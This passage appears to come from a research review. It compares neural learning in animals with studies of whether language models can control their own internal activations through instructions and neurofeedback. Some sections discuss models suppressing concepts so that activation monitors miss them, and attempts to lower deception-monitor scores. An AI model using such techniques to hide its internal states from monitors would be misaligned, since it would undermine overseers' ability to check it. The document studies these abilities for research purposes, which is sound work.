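Activity before a movement starts provides some evidence for changed inputs. In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022) trained monkeys to reach while a force pushed their arms off course. As the monkeys learned to compensate, preparatory activity in motor cortex changed in step with their behavior. We would expect this if another area had learned to send motor cortex a different input before the reach.

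Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, looked for such changes across several brain areas. Two monkeys moved a cursor in three dimensions with their neural activity, and for 300 trials the experimenters rotated the cursor's visible path by 30 degrees. Neurons in motor and premotor cortex controlled the cursor, and neurons in the parietal reach region helped control it in only some sessions.

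If a monkey re-aims, it should plan a movement rotated the opposite way to the cursor, and neurons that don't influence the cursor should change their activity too. Ferrea and colleagues found that activity in both the frontal and parietal areas reflected the corrected command better than the rotated path on the screen, even before the cursor moved. The change also appeared in neurons that were not connected to the decoder. But a rotation has an unusually simple solution, aiming to one side, so the result is weaker evidence of how animals learn scrambled decoders.

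Inputs also seem to shape motor cortex activity while a person uses an interface. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, asked two paralyzed people to make cursor movements lasting either under a second or about two seconds. During the long movements, neural activity changed quickly at first. The rate of change then fell by about 93%, and the activity held a steady pattern, different from the one at rest, until the cursor arrived. If the circuit had been running on its own after an initial input, its activity would have kept changing, so the steady pattern probably depended on continued input from elsewhere. This supports the assumption that commands drive motor cortex throughout a movement, but the experiment did not test learning.

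*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* provides the strongest evidence against the idea that learning happens only upstream of motor cortex. Mice in the study learned within minutes to make a chosen neuron more active. The researchers first simulated the task in two networks, one in which only the connections bringing inputs into motor cortex could change and one in which only the connections within it could. Both networks learned in tens of trials and mainly changed the activity of a few neurons, so neither fast learning nor selective control shows which connections changed.

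When the researchers stimulated neurons directly in the simulations, a rise in the correlation between two neurons went with a stronger effect of one on the other only if connections within motor cortex had changed. The mice also showed this relation, though very weakly, as described in the previous section. The researchers conclude that purely upstream learning does not fit their data, but they allow that upstream areas may contribute. However, they measured the connections at the end of consecutive days, so the changes could have occurred overnight instead of during the minutes in which the mice learned.

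## What a language model can do to its activations when asked

Researchers could not keep the connections between the mice's neurons from changing while the animals learned, but they can freeze a language model's weights. The model's activations then depend only on the text it processes, so it can produce only activations that some text produces.

The set of activations a language model can produce is unusually well defined. A vocabulary contains a finite number of tokens and a prompt has a maximum length, so there are finitely many prompts, counting any text the model writes itself as part of the prompt. Each prompt produces one activation vector per token at a given layer. If someone could run every prompt and plot the vectors from one layer, the plot would show every activation the model can produce there, as an enormous number of separate points with empty space between them.

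### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering a model from outside can push its activity into that empty space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that the resulting activations almost surely match no prompt, where "almost surely" means with probability one. (A map is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space.)

The result is nearly obvious for a steering vector chosen at random, because the prompts' activations are isolated points and a random shift has no chance of landing exactly on one. But engineers usually compute a steering vector by running two contrasting sets of prompts through the model and subtracting one average activation from the other. That vector depends on the same weights as the prompts' activations, so it is conceivable that shifts along it would systematically land on one of them.

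The proof excludes this by treating the weights W as the variable. For a steered prompt s and any other prompt s′, let

g(W) = |h(s′, W) − h̃(s, W)|²

where h is the natural activation and h̃ the steered one, so g is zero only if the two coincide. If the network's components are real-analytic (they equal their own Taylor series near every point), then g is too. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume, much as sin x is zero only at isolated points on the line. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which g is not zero. Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for each kind of prompt pair. When the two tokens stand at different positions, for instance, they set everything to zero except the vectors that mark those positions, which makes the activations easy to calculate.

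The probability that randomly chosen initial weights make g zero is then zero, and earlier work showed that a finite number of training steps preserves this kind of guarantee. An engineer could still design a vector that makes one steered activation match a natural one, but another theorem shows that the activations would almost surely differ again at the next token.

The theorem also assumes that the two contrasting sets each contain at least two prompts, which must not all have the same length or share a token at the same position. Finally, it assumes exact arithmetic. Real computers round numbers, so two different activations could become identical, and the proof does not cover this.

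Mishra and colleagues also tested three small chat models, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. They ran a search that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every vocabulary token at the first position, keeping the one whose activation matches, and moving on to the next position. The search recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The nearest natural activations usually belonged to the original prompt, even when the steering was strong.

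A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the search covered every possibility for the first position. A longer prompt might still produce the steered activations at later positions. To test this, the team put up to 64 examples of steered responses before the prompt, but this brought the activations no closer, even when it changed the model's responses. In another test, a model copied a steered response word for word, but its activations at those words still did not match the steered ones, which shows that a model can produce the same text from different activations.

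### Coming close without matching

The theorem rules out an exact match but doesn't limit how close a prompt can come. Fractions, for example, have total length zero on the number line, yet there is a fraction as close as you like to any number. Prompts of limited length can't come arbitrarily close to every activation, because there are only finitely many of them, but the gaps could be too small to matter.

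Simple counting does not rule this out. Dividing each of 4,096 axes into ten steps gives a grid of 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ points. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴¹⁰⁰ prompts of 820 tokens, more than enough for one per grid point. Real activations are surely much more clustered than an even spread over the grid, which leaves many grid points with no prompt nearby. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

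Matching a steered activation's probe score also requires much less than matching the activation itself. A prompt can produce an activation with the same score that differs in every other respect. The theorem therefore does not limit the scores a model can reach, and researchers have to test how far a model can move along a given direction by prompting it to do so.

### Thinking about bread while copying a sentence

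An experiment on Anthropic's Claude models introduced a simple way to do this. The experimenters ask the model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and to write nothing else. In a comparison condition, they tell it not to think about the word. As in Li and colleagues' tests of implicit control, the model writes the same text in both conditions, so only the instruction can explain a difference in the activations.

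Every Claude model tested represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The difference usually appeared in the second half of the layers. In Claude Opus 4.1, it had disappeared by the last layer, where activity mostly determines the next token. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and ten concepts, including bread, lightning and deserts. To find the direction for bread, they took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about Bread" and subtracted the average activation for 99 unrelated words. They then projected the activation at each token of the copied sentence onto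 this direction and averaged the results.

Their main measure compares these averages with those from prompts that contain no instruction and never mention the concept:

d′ = (mean with instruction − mean without) / (standard deviation without)

If the projection averages 2 without the instruction, varies by 0.5 from sentence to sentence, and rises to 6 with the instruction, d′ is 8. The table shows the 25 models' results. Every row except intensity uses d′ or a closely related measure.

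| Instruction | What the figure measures | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | Rise above baseline | 0.74 | 8.14 | 16.06 |
| Do not think about it | Fall below baseline | −0.35 | 0.21 | 1.45 |
| Think at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Rank correlation with the level requested | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Think only at the beginning, middle or end | Extra concentration in that part | −0.22 | 3.24 | 6.77 |
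| Think only at a given layer | Extra concentration at that layer | −0.035 | 0.012 | 0.054 |

The first two rows report each model's best layer, so they would come out slightly positive even if the instruction did nothing. The large values in the first row are also partly due to averaging, because a sentence's average varies less than its individual tokens do. A readout of one token would show a smaller effect.

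The word "bread" alone might cause part of the rise, since the baseline prompts leave it out. But the projection stays near the baseline for "do not think about bread", which also contains the word. The intensity test controls for this too, because all four of its prompts name the concept and differ only in a number.

### How fine the control is

Most models ordered the four intensities well, but the rank correlation doesn't measure how far apart they were. Plain words worked less reliably than numbers. For example, telling Mistral Small 3.1 to think "intensely" about a concept weakened that concept in its activations.

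Models could also concentrate a concept in one part of the sentence, most reliably at the end. They were much worse at starting and stopping at a specified point. When Kowalski and colleagues asked for the concept only after the fourth word or only in the first half, the changes came too early in some models and too late in others. Asking for it only on punctuation or only on adjectives did not work at all, even though an ordinary instruction to think about a concept has its strongest effect on punctuation and on words like "the".

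No model could confine a concept to one layer. This is hard because whatever one layer writes to the residual stream remains there in later layers unless another component cancels it. The effect of the instruction also peaked in the last 15% of the layers in 19 of the 25 models, so a model told to use an early layer must produce activity where the instruction normally has little effect.

The team combined its six measures, including one for the kind of word where the concept was weakest, into a single score. They rescaled each measure so that 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, took the geometric mean G, and reported S = 2G − 1. Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.54, with Llama 3.1 8B the highest. A model with full control on four measures and none on suppression or layers would score 2 × 0.25^(1/6) − 1, or about 0.59, so Llama's score is close to the maximum possible without those two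 abilities.

Bigger models did not score higher, and within most families newer models scored lower. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models scored lowest. Two Olmo models have published checkpoints from throughout training. Their scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 by the end, although neither model was trained to control its activations at any stage. These are single estimates without error bars, but they suggest that ordinary training produces some of the ability.

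Harder problems did not clearly weaken a model's ability to control its activations. Gemma 3 27B was told to think about a concept while factoring polynomials, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 11% as the problems got harder. The concept's strength in its activations declined slightly on average, but the decline was within the margin of error. The instruction to think about the concept did not reduce the model's accuracy.

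### Suppressing a concept

The gap between the first two rows of the table partly reflects how little activity related to the concept there was at the start. A model copying a sentence about a bus has little bread-related activity, so it has plenty of room to raise the projection and little reason to have a way of lowering it. Most of the 25 models suppressed the concept in the weak sense that naming it left activity at its resting level. Only Gemma 4 31B pushed activity much below that level, and it was also among the worst at strengthening a concept.

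In the Claude experiment, by contrast, a trace of the forbidden word usually remained. The two studies used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. The Claude experiment used cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the activation vector. The projection also depends on its length:

projection = (length of the activation vector) × (cosine of its angle to the concept direction)

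When Gemma 3 27B was told not to think about a concept, the cosine stayed above baseline in the later layers. The activation vectors also became shorter, which brought the projection back down to near baseline. Suppression can therefore appear to fail when measured by cosine and to work when measured by projection, though both measures are reasonable. Kowalski and colleagues also found that several kinds of monitor often missed suppressed concepts in a task where the instruction to suppress them was plainly visible.

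In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about suppression. The title refers to a finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and compared prompts that forbade a concept with prompts that never mentioned it, counting only responses in which the model avoided naming the concept. The probes' output, which ranges from 0 to 1, was up to 0.63 higher for the forbidden concept when averaged over all the tokens, and it stayed higher through nearly all the layers.

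But an average over all the tokens appears to include the instruction, and a model has to represent the word "knife" to read an instruction not to mention knives. The average could therefore be high even if the forbidden concept is barely represented in the text that follows. When Ramnauth and Scassellati read only the last token, the increase was smaller, at most 0.28, and it faded in deeper layers. This is easier to reconcile with the copying experiments, where activations were read only from tokens the model wrote and control appeared mostly in the deeper layers.

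A model may even need to represent a concept in order to avoid it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on sentences that implied something without naming it. One sentence described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Removing the direction for "France" from layers between about 40% and 55% of the way through the model made it wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. The same removal hardly affected its ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. Avoiding a word in the output is a different task from not thinking about it, but a model that uses one representation for both would have difficulty suppressing it completely.

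### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues found the direction for "France" with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It identifies activity that would make the model more likely to say the word, rather than activity that accompanies the concept.

Suppose we nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. The lens averages it over many tokens and 1,000 texts:

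J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The model's own table, W_U, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives W_U J_ℓ, which has one row per token. The row for "orange" is a direction at layer ℓ, and moving activations along it makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "orange" now or later. Averaging over texts matters because an activation may lead to a word in one context without representing that word in general.

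The researchers read an activation by multiplying it by the table and listing the highest-scoring words. At layers between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, the list often includes words for ideas that appear in neither the prompt nor the response. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider". Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changes the answer from 8 to 6.

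There are more vocabulary tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so these directions together can describe any activation. To pick out a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be built from positive amounts of only a few directions, typically no more than 25. For example, if three arrows lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, any point can be reached using positive amounts of at most two of them, but if only one arrow is allowed, the reachable points form three rays. The J-space is a collection of such shapes in many dimensions, so it is not a flat subspace like the intrinsic manifold.

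The J-space also accounts for little of the activation variance, at most 10% at any layer. For directions found with prompts like "Tell me about bread", the share is typically 6 or 7%.

### Moving the J-space on instruction

Gurnee and colleagues used the copying task to test whether models can change what the lens shows. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The top word in the lens was "orange" over a range of layers in the middle of "crookedly". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. In the last few layers, the lens showed the rest of "crookedly".

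The target concepts almost never reached the top of the lens without an instruction, but often did with one, and more often in larger Claude models. Kowalski and colleagues found no such trend with size in the open models. They suggest that control in newer models may have moved to forms their measure misses, such as the J-space. This is still a guess, because the two studies used different models as well as different measures.

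Just mentioning a concept to the model made it appear in the lens almost as often as telling the model to focus on it, and telling it not to think about the concept had about the same effect as mentioning it. The concept appeared much less often, though still sometimes, when the instruction called it irrelevant to the task. So the model's apparent failure to suppress a concept is partly due to how the instruction was worded.

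In another version of the test, the concept the model was told not to think about appeared in nearly every trial. The lens also showed "damn" in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the same model before its training as an assistant. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret the words as the model registering its own failure, but they did not show that the failure causes them to appear, and the instruction alone might be enough to produce them.

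### A candidate for the controllable part

The most direct evidence that instructions move the J-space more than other activity comes from a test of imagined properties. The researchers showed a model some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. They did the same with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. For each property, they measured how strongly its name appeared in the lens. They also trained a probe for the property on real examples and removed the part of the probe that lay in the J-space.

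Instructing the model to imagine a property usually raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations, but it moved the rest of the probe by no more than about one. Real examples of these properties, such as actual Python code, moved that part by three to six standard deviations.

This evidence suggests that the J-space is a better guess than the high-variance subspace for where a model can move its activations when instructed. At least 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, so PCA would mostly find activity that these instructions don't change. Similarly, the idle direction in the previous section varied little in a recording but took little input to move. The comparison with PCA is indirect, though, because the test compared the J-space with the rest of a probe, not with the leading principal components.

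The Jacobian lens measures how activity affects outputs, which engineers call observability. The J-space was not designed to measure controllability, which is how inputs affect activity. A direction can have one property without the other. For example, text might be unable to move a direction that strongly affects the output. The lens is therefore good at finding activity that matters for what a model says, but separate experiments were needed to show that instructions can move that activity.

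The imagined-property test is also a hard test of whether instructions can change activity outside the J-space. A model needs an accurate record of the code it is reading, and changing that record on request would usually be a mistake. It can hold an unrelated idea in mind without overriding anything. The result may mean that instructions cannot easily change how a model perceives text but can still change other activity outside the J-space.

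The large effects that Kowalski and colleagues found could come entirely from the J-space, entirely from outside it, or from both, and we cannot tell which from a single projection. If 6.5% of the squared length of a unit-length concept direction lies in the J-space, the part inside has length √0.065, or about 0.25. Moving activity four units along that part alone raises the projection onto the whole direction by about one unit, so a change inside the J-space could produce the whole rise in the projection onto "bread".

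Instructions may also have to share limited capacity. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to hold two concepts in mind, the concepts appeared together at the same token about as often as chance would predict. But when they paired a concept with an arithmetic problem, the two rarely appeared together. At tokens where one appeared, the other appeared only 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. The model still managed both tasks in most trials by using different tokens for each, but the answer to the arithmetic problem reached the top of the lens in only 72% of trials, down from 95% when arithmetic was the model's only task.

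## Neurofeedback experiments on language models

In neurofeedback experiments, researchers show a language model scores computed from its own activations, and the model has to change those scores without being told what they measure. A monkey learning a new decoder has a similar task, because it sees only a cursor and has to discover which activity moves it. An instruction to think about bread, by contrast, tells a model what to represent. The first results suggested that models could change their scores along a limited set of directions. Later studies examined whether the models had changed how they process text or had only learned which sentences get which scores.

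### Labels from a model's own activations

Li and colleagues, whom some papers cite as Ji-An and colleagues, worked with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They took 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable or unacceptable behavior, and used half to find directions and half for the experiment. For each sentence they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens at one layer, which gave a vector h̄, and then computed a label:

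y = 1 if w·h̄ > θ, otherwise y = 0

Here w is the chosen direction and θ is the median projection, so each label applies to half the sentences.

Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, gave one choice of w, a morality direction that separated acceptable behavior from unacceptable. The other choices were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512, numbered in decreasing order of variance. Most components overlapped little with the morality direction, so they had no obvious meaning.

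Each prompt contained up to 256 sentences with their labels, all based on the same direction, followed by one of three tasks. In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the other two, it was told to imitate label 0 or label 1, either while writing its own sentence (explicit control) or while processing one from the dataset (implicit control). The researchers also swapped the two labels in half of the prompts, in case the digits 0 and 1 themselves affected the activations.

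### What the models could report and move

The models reported labels more accurately as they saw more examples. They learned the morality labels fastest and best, and did better with high-variance components than with low-variance ones. They still did much worse than a simple classifier applied directly to the activations, so their reports used only some of the information the activations contained.

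Li and colleagues measured control with Cohen's d:

d = (mean projection when imitating 1 − mean projection when imitating 0) / standard deviation within each group

In the explicit task, d was largest for the morality direction, smaller for components 1 to 8, and smallest for components 32 to 512. Because d is the shift divided by the standard deviation, high-variance directions have no automatic advantage. A direction with ten times the standard deviation has to shift ten times as far to reach the same d.

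Control was stronger in deeper layers and larger models. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push the morality score beyond the score's usual range. The directions ranked in much the same order in the implicit task, but the effects were weaker, and close to zero in early layers. The results also held in replications with datasets on true and false statements, emotions, and sycophancy.

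The models may have had weak control of low-variance components because they can't move their activations along those directions, or because they never worked out which direction the labels referred to. The second explanation is plausible because the models were also worse at predicting the labels for those components in the reporting task. A direction can be easy to move along but hard to discover, like the idle direction in the earlier table of gains, so these values of d do not measure controllability alone.

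### The proposed metacognitive space

Li and colleagues concluded that the directions a model can report or control span a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the model's full activation space. To estimate its size for control, they looked at side effects. A prompt that targets one component usually moves activity along others too, so they computed

precision = |d along the target component| / average |d| along 512 components

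A precision above 1 means the prompt moves the target more than it moves a typical component. Average precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. The team therefore estimated that the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has between 32 and 128 controllable dimensions out of 4,096.

The measure tests components one at a time, so it can't show how many dimensions the model controls. Suppose every prompt, whatever its target, moved activity equally along components 1 and 2 and along nothing else. Precision would be 256 for both components, yet the model would control only one direction, their sum. To show that it controls two, a researcher would have to get it to move one component without the other. The team also tested no components between 32 and 128. The results are good evidence that control gets weaker and less selective as variance falls, but weak evidence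 for any particular number of dimensions.

### Learning which sentences score well

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could succeed at the explicit task without using its activations. If sentences about helping people have label 1 and sentences about harming them have label 0, a model told to imitate label 1 can write another sentence about helping people, as could anyone who read the examples. The words then produce the required activations.

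Aoki and colleagues use the philosophical idea of privileged access in their argument, meaning a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. For example, you can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while other people have to infer it. They say a language model has privileged access when its internal states encode a quantity that an observer cannot reliably recover from the model's input and output text.

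Earlier work by Song and colleagues tested whether language models can report their own temperature, the setting that determines how random their choice of words is. Models sometimes report it correctly, but this need not show self-knowledge, because they may be inferring the temperature from the text they have written. A model that has just written a deliberately "crazy" sentence tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting, and a different model can infer the temperature from the same text equally well.

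Aoki and colleagues raise a similar objection to the implicit task. After seeing the examples, a model may prepare to write a kind sentence, and its activations may still reflect that plan while it processes the sentence the researchers supply instead.

This objection counts against privileged access, but the implicit results can still be self-steering. If a plan to write something kind changes the activations on a sentence about theft, the model has changed how it processes that sentence. It learned the target from the wording of the examples, much as a model told to think about bread learns its target from the instruction. The results therefore don't show that a model can find an unnamed direction by monitoring its own activations.

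### Repeating one sentence for fifty turns

To remove the clues in the text, Aoki and colleagues told a model to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and to get the highest score it could. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models with probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth at five depths. Each probe gave a probability p, such as the probability that the sentence was positive. In one condition the score was 100p, rounded down. In another it was 100 minus that number, so the model had to lower p to raise its score. In a third condition the scores were random numbers.

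With the sentiment probes in the middle layers, p rose over the session in all three conditions. If the team had only rewarded a high p, they would have mistaken this drift for control. They therefore tested whether p ended higher when the score rewarded a high p than when it rewarded a low one. They also asked the models to classify the sentence themselves, for example as positive or negative, and compared the answers in the same way.

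Of the 120 tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction after a correction for multiple testing. The results varied widely between models and datasets:

| Tests | Significant |
|---|---|
| All sentiment tests | 24 of 40 |
| All true-or-false tests | 8 of 40 |
| All tests of Qwen3-8B | 19 of 30 |
| All tests of Qwen3-32B | 6 of 30 |

Chance would produce far fewer significant results than this, so the feedback clearly affected the models, but they may not have been controlling their activations. The two conditions put different numbers into the conversation, and a model's activations could change just because those numbers are in its input. Three of the six significant probe results for true-or-false statements came from the first layer, where only one round of attention could have combined the instruction, the sentence and the scores. A high score is also good news,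 which might by itself raise a sentiment probe's output. And in at least six of the probe tests that were not significant, the one-sided p-value was 1.000, which means that the probe's output moved very consistently in the wrong direction.

All the effects were below 0.5 on both of the team's measures of effect size, one of which was Cohen's d. Telling the models that a probe was reading their activations did not help, with 38 of the 120 tests significant in that condition. Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models had no reliable control, but they note that failure on this task does not prove that the ability is absent, since a model has to discover the target as well as move toward it.

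### Bringing in an outside writer

Li's team let the models use clues in the text, and Aoki's team removed the text as a variable. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested both setups in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, and added a condition in which another model writes the sentences. The scores always come from the activations of one model, the subject, as it processes each sentence. The writer, either the subject or a different model, sees the score and writes the next sentence.

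The table shows which explanations for a change in score remain possible in each condition.

| Source of the sentences | The writer learns from the conversation which text scores well | The subject uses its own activations to choose text | The subject changes how it processes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Another model | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
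| The researchers, who repeat one sentence | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

If a model can use its own activations to choose better sentences, it should move its score more than an equally skilled outside writer can. The score should also move on a fixed sentence if the model can change how it processes text.

### Readouts that are hard to guess

A writer can easily guess what raises a sentiment score, so most of the 42 readouts in the study have no obvious connection to the meaning of a sentence. Thirty of them use a direction v. The score is the average, over the tokens of the sentence, of

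cos(h − μ, v)

where h is the activation at a token and μ is the model's average activation over 20,000 sentences. The readouts fall into four groups:

- Six are probes for sentiment, morality and truth, which the team included for comparison.
- Twelve use random directions within bands of principal components, with ranks from 20 to 199, 200 to 999, or 1,000 to 2,999.
- Twelve use directions from the part of the activations that a separate language model's summary of the sentence cannot predict.
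- Twelve measure how sharply the activations turn, or how abruptly they change, from one token to the next.

Most readouts came in pairs, one computed a third of the way through the layers and one computed two thirds of the way through. The team rescaled each readout so that its median over ordinary sentences was 50 and its 1st and 99th percentiles were 100 points apart. If the values follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21.5 points.

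The guessing can be hard. In one session, Qwen3.5-27B had to maximize a readout from one of the principal-component bands. A sentence about the secrets of an ancient library scored 78, but the model's next sentence, a similar one about a mysterious artifact that whispered ancient secrets, scored 21.

### Separating control from drift and skill

Scores can drift as a conversation gets longer, whatever the model does. The team therefore paired each real session with one or more control sessions that had the same instructions but displayed random numbers from 0 to 100. The control effect, τ, is the average readout in the real sessions minus the average in the control sessions.

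Real scores might still shift the activations in a way that has nothing to do with the goal. To cancel such shifts, the team ran every test with instructions to maximize the score and with instructions to minimize it, and calculated the objective difference:

objective difference = τ_max − τ_min

Suppose real feedback raises a readout by 3 points when the model is told to maximize it and by 2 points when the model is told to minimize it. The objective difference is only 1 point, because 2 points of the increase occur under either instruction.

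A further calculation compares a model with outside writers of the same skill. For every pair of different models, the team fitted

effect of writer W on subject S ≈ m + a_W + b_S

where m is the average effect, a_W is how much better than average the writer is, and b_S is how much more easily than average the subject's scores move. The effect counts as positive when the score moves in the instructed direction. The diagonal excess is the effect a model has on its own scores minus what this formula predicts for it. (The name comes from a grid of writers and subjects, in which the models that write for themselves lie on the diagonal.) For example, if m is 5, a model's skill as a writer is 8 and its susceptibility as a subject is 2, the formula predicts 15 points when it writes for itself. If it achieves 16, its diagonal excess is 1. The team replaced negative predictions with zero, so that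 a model that moved nothing could not appear to have an advantage.

### Free writing

Five models each wrote for themselves and for the other four, in 168,000 sessions of 20 turns. Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by an average of 24 points by the last turn when writing for itself, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B moved theirs by no more than one point.

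However, Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores about as much as their own, and no model had a diagonal excess significantly above zero. Gemma and Qwen were good at the game, but the experiment gives no evidence that access to their own activations helped them. Even with obscure readouts, a capable writer can learn from 20 turns of feedback which sentences tend to score well.

Changes in how the subject processes text can't explain most of the 24 points either. The subject gets the same instructions and scores no matter which model writes the sentences. If Gemma could substantially change its own scores by processing text differently, they should also have changed when Mistral or OLMo wrote the sentences, but no subject's scores changed with either writer.

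The test could have missed a small advantage. Only two of the five writers moved the scores much, so there were few skilled outsiders to compare them with. The formula also assumes that the effects of skill and susceptibility add together. If a skilled writer gains more from a responsive subject than from an unresponsive one, the formula's predictions could be a few points off.

### The same sentence at every turn

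Baldelli and colleagues then tested ten models with fixed sentences. They used 40 sentences for 30 turns each and inserted the model's replies themselves, so the models generated no text at all. Three models showed control at the last turn:

| Model | Objective difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 |
| Each of the other seven | Within 0.2 of zero |

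The effect appeared within a few turns in the two Qwen models and lasted. In Gemma it appeared only near the end, and at the last turn it was visible only when the instructions explained how the readout worked. That explanation made no difference in the Qwen models.

These effects are tiny: a difference of 1.8 points is about 0.08 standard deviations if the readouts follow a bell curve. When Kowalski and colleagues told models to think about a named concept, the median rise was about 8 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because activity related to bread, for example, varies very little across sentences unrelated to bread. But it suggests that models can strengthen a concept they can name far more easily than they can find an obscure direction from a list of scores.

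The confidence intervals for the fixed-sentence results account for the choice of sentences but not the choice of readouts. Feedback may have side effects that are unrelated to the goal and differ between the two instructions. Along a random direction, these would look like success as often as failure. If they were typically 5 points per readout and independent across readouts, the average over 42 readouts would still be off by about 5/√42, or 0.8 points. The real side effects appear to be smaller, since the results for seven models are close to zero. The results for the two Qwen models are therefore hard to dismiss, while Gemma's 0.4 points are less secure.

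Most of the effect in the Qwen models came from readouts two thirds of the way through the layers, while readouts a third of the way through barely changed. The transformer's structure may explain this. When layer ℓ processes a token, its attention step reads earlier tokens as they stood after layer ℓ − 1. Only higher layers can read the earlier activations at layer ℓ that determined the score, and their results can return to layer ℓ only if the model writes them out as text, which it can't do when the sentence is fixed. Layer ℓ then has to rely on the displayed scores and on what the layers below it have computed, and an early layer has few layers below it. This limit doesn't apply when the model writes freely, because its choice of each word can draw on every layer.

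Baldelli and colleagues also ran fixed-sentence tests with six monitors, trained to detect deception and five other concepts. On average across the monitors, none of the eight models lowered the score as instructed. Qwen3.5-27B could raise it, with an objective difference of about one point. Letting the models reason before each sentence produced no lasting control. Kowalski and colleagues had also found that models strengthen a concept much more readily than they suppress it.

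### Variance and control with the text fixed

If language models had a limit like the one in monkeys, control should weaken from high-variance to low-variance directions even when the text gives no clues. The principal-component bands in Baldelli and colleagues' study are the closest existing test of this. The team plots the fixed-sentence result for each readout but gives no numbers for the bands and does not compare them, commenting only on the difference between depths.

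A comparison of the bands would also omit components 1 to 8, where Li and colleagues found the strongest control, because the bands start at rank 20. Each band has only four readouts, two at each depth. The team chose them from random candidates because simple features of the text, such as sentence length, predicted them poorly. This makes the readouts good for testing whether a writer can guess the target, but it may also make them unusual among directions with similar variance.

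The best evidence that variance matters is therefore still Li and colleagues' ranking of components, which does not separate how hard a direction is to move from how hard it is to identify. Even a clear decline across the bands would not reproduce the monkey experiment, because ordinary sentences produce some variation along every component the two teams used. Failure with the lowest-ranked components would be more like the result of Busch and colleagues, whose participants could not learn to control the component of their brain activity that varied least.

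## Learning by changing the connections

The language models in the neurofeedback experiments had frozen weights, so they could change their scores only through the text they processed. Training changes the weights, so it can also change scores along directions that no prompt affects. Its speed depends on which weights can change and on what information about the readout is available to the learner.

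### How far one training step moves a score

A score s = v·h depends on the network's weights through the activity h. The vector w contains all the trainable weights, and the matrix J contains the derivatives ∂h/∂w, with a row for each unit and a column for each weight. A small change Δw in the weights changes the activity by about JΔw, and so changes the score by about (Jᵀv)·Δw.

Gradient descent, the basis of nearly all modern training, changes the weights in whichever direction improves the result fastest. To raise the score, it makes the change Δw = ηJᵀv, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. One step then raises the score by about

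Δs = η|Jᵀv|² = η vᵀJJᵀv

This has the same form as the controllability formula for inputs, with J in place of the table of gains G. The smallest weight change that raises the score by 1 has length about 1/|Jᵀv|, so small weight changes are also enough to move the activations along a direction that moves quickly under training.

Suppose the last layer before the readout is trainable, so that h = Wx, where x is the activity of the layer below. The score is the sum of vᵢWᵢⱼxⱼ over all i and j, and its derivative with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is vᵢxⱼ. The squares of these derivatives add up to

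|Jᵀv|² = |v|²|x|² = |x|²

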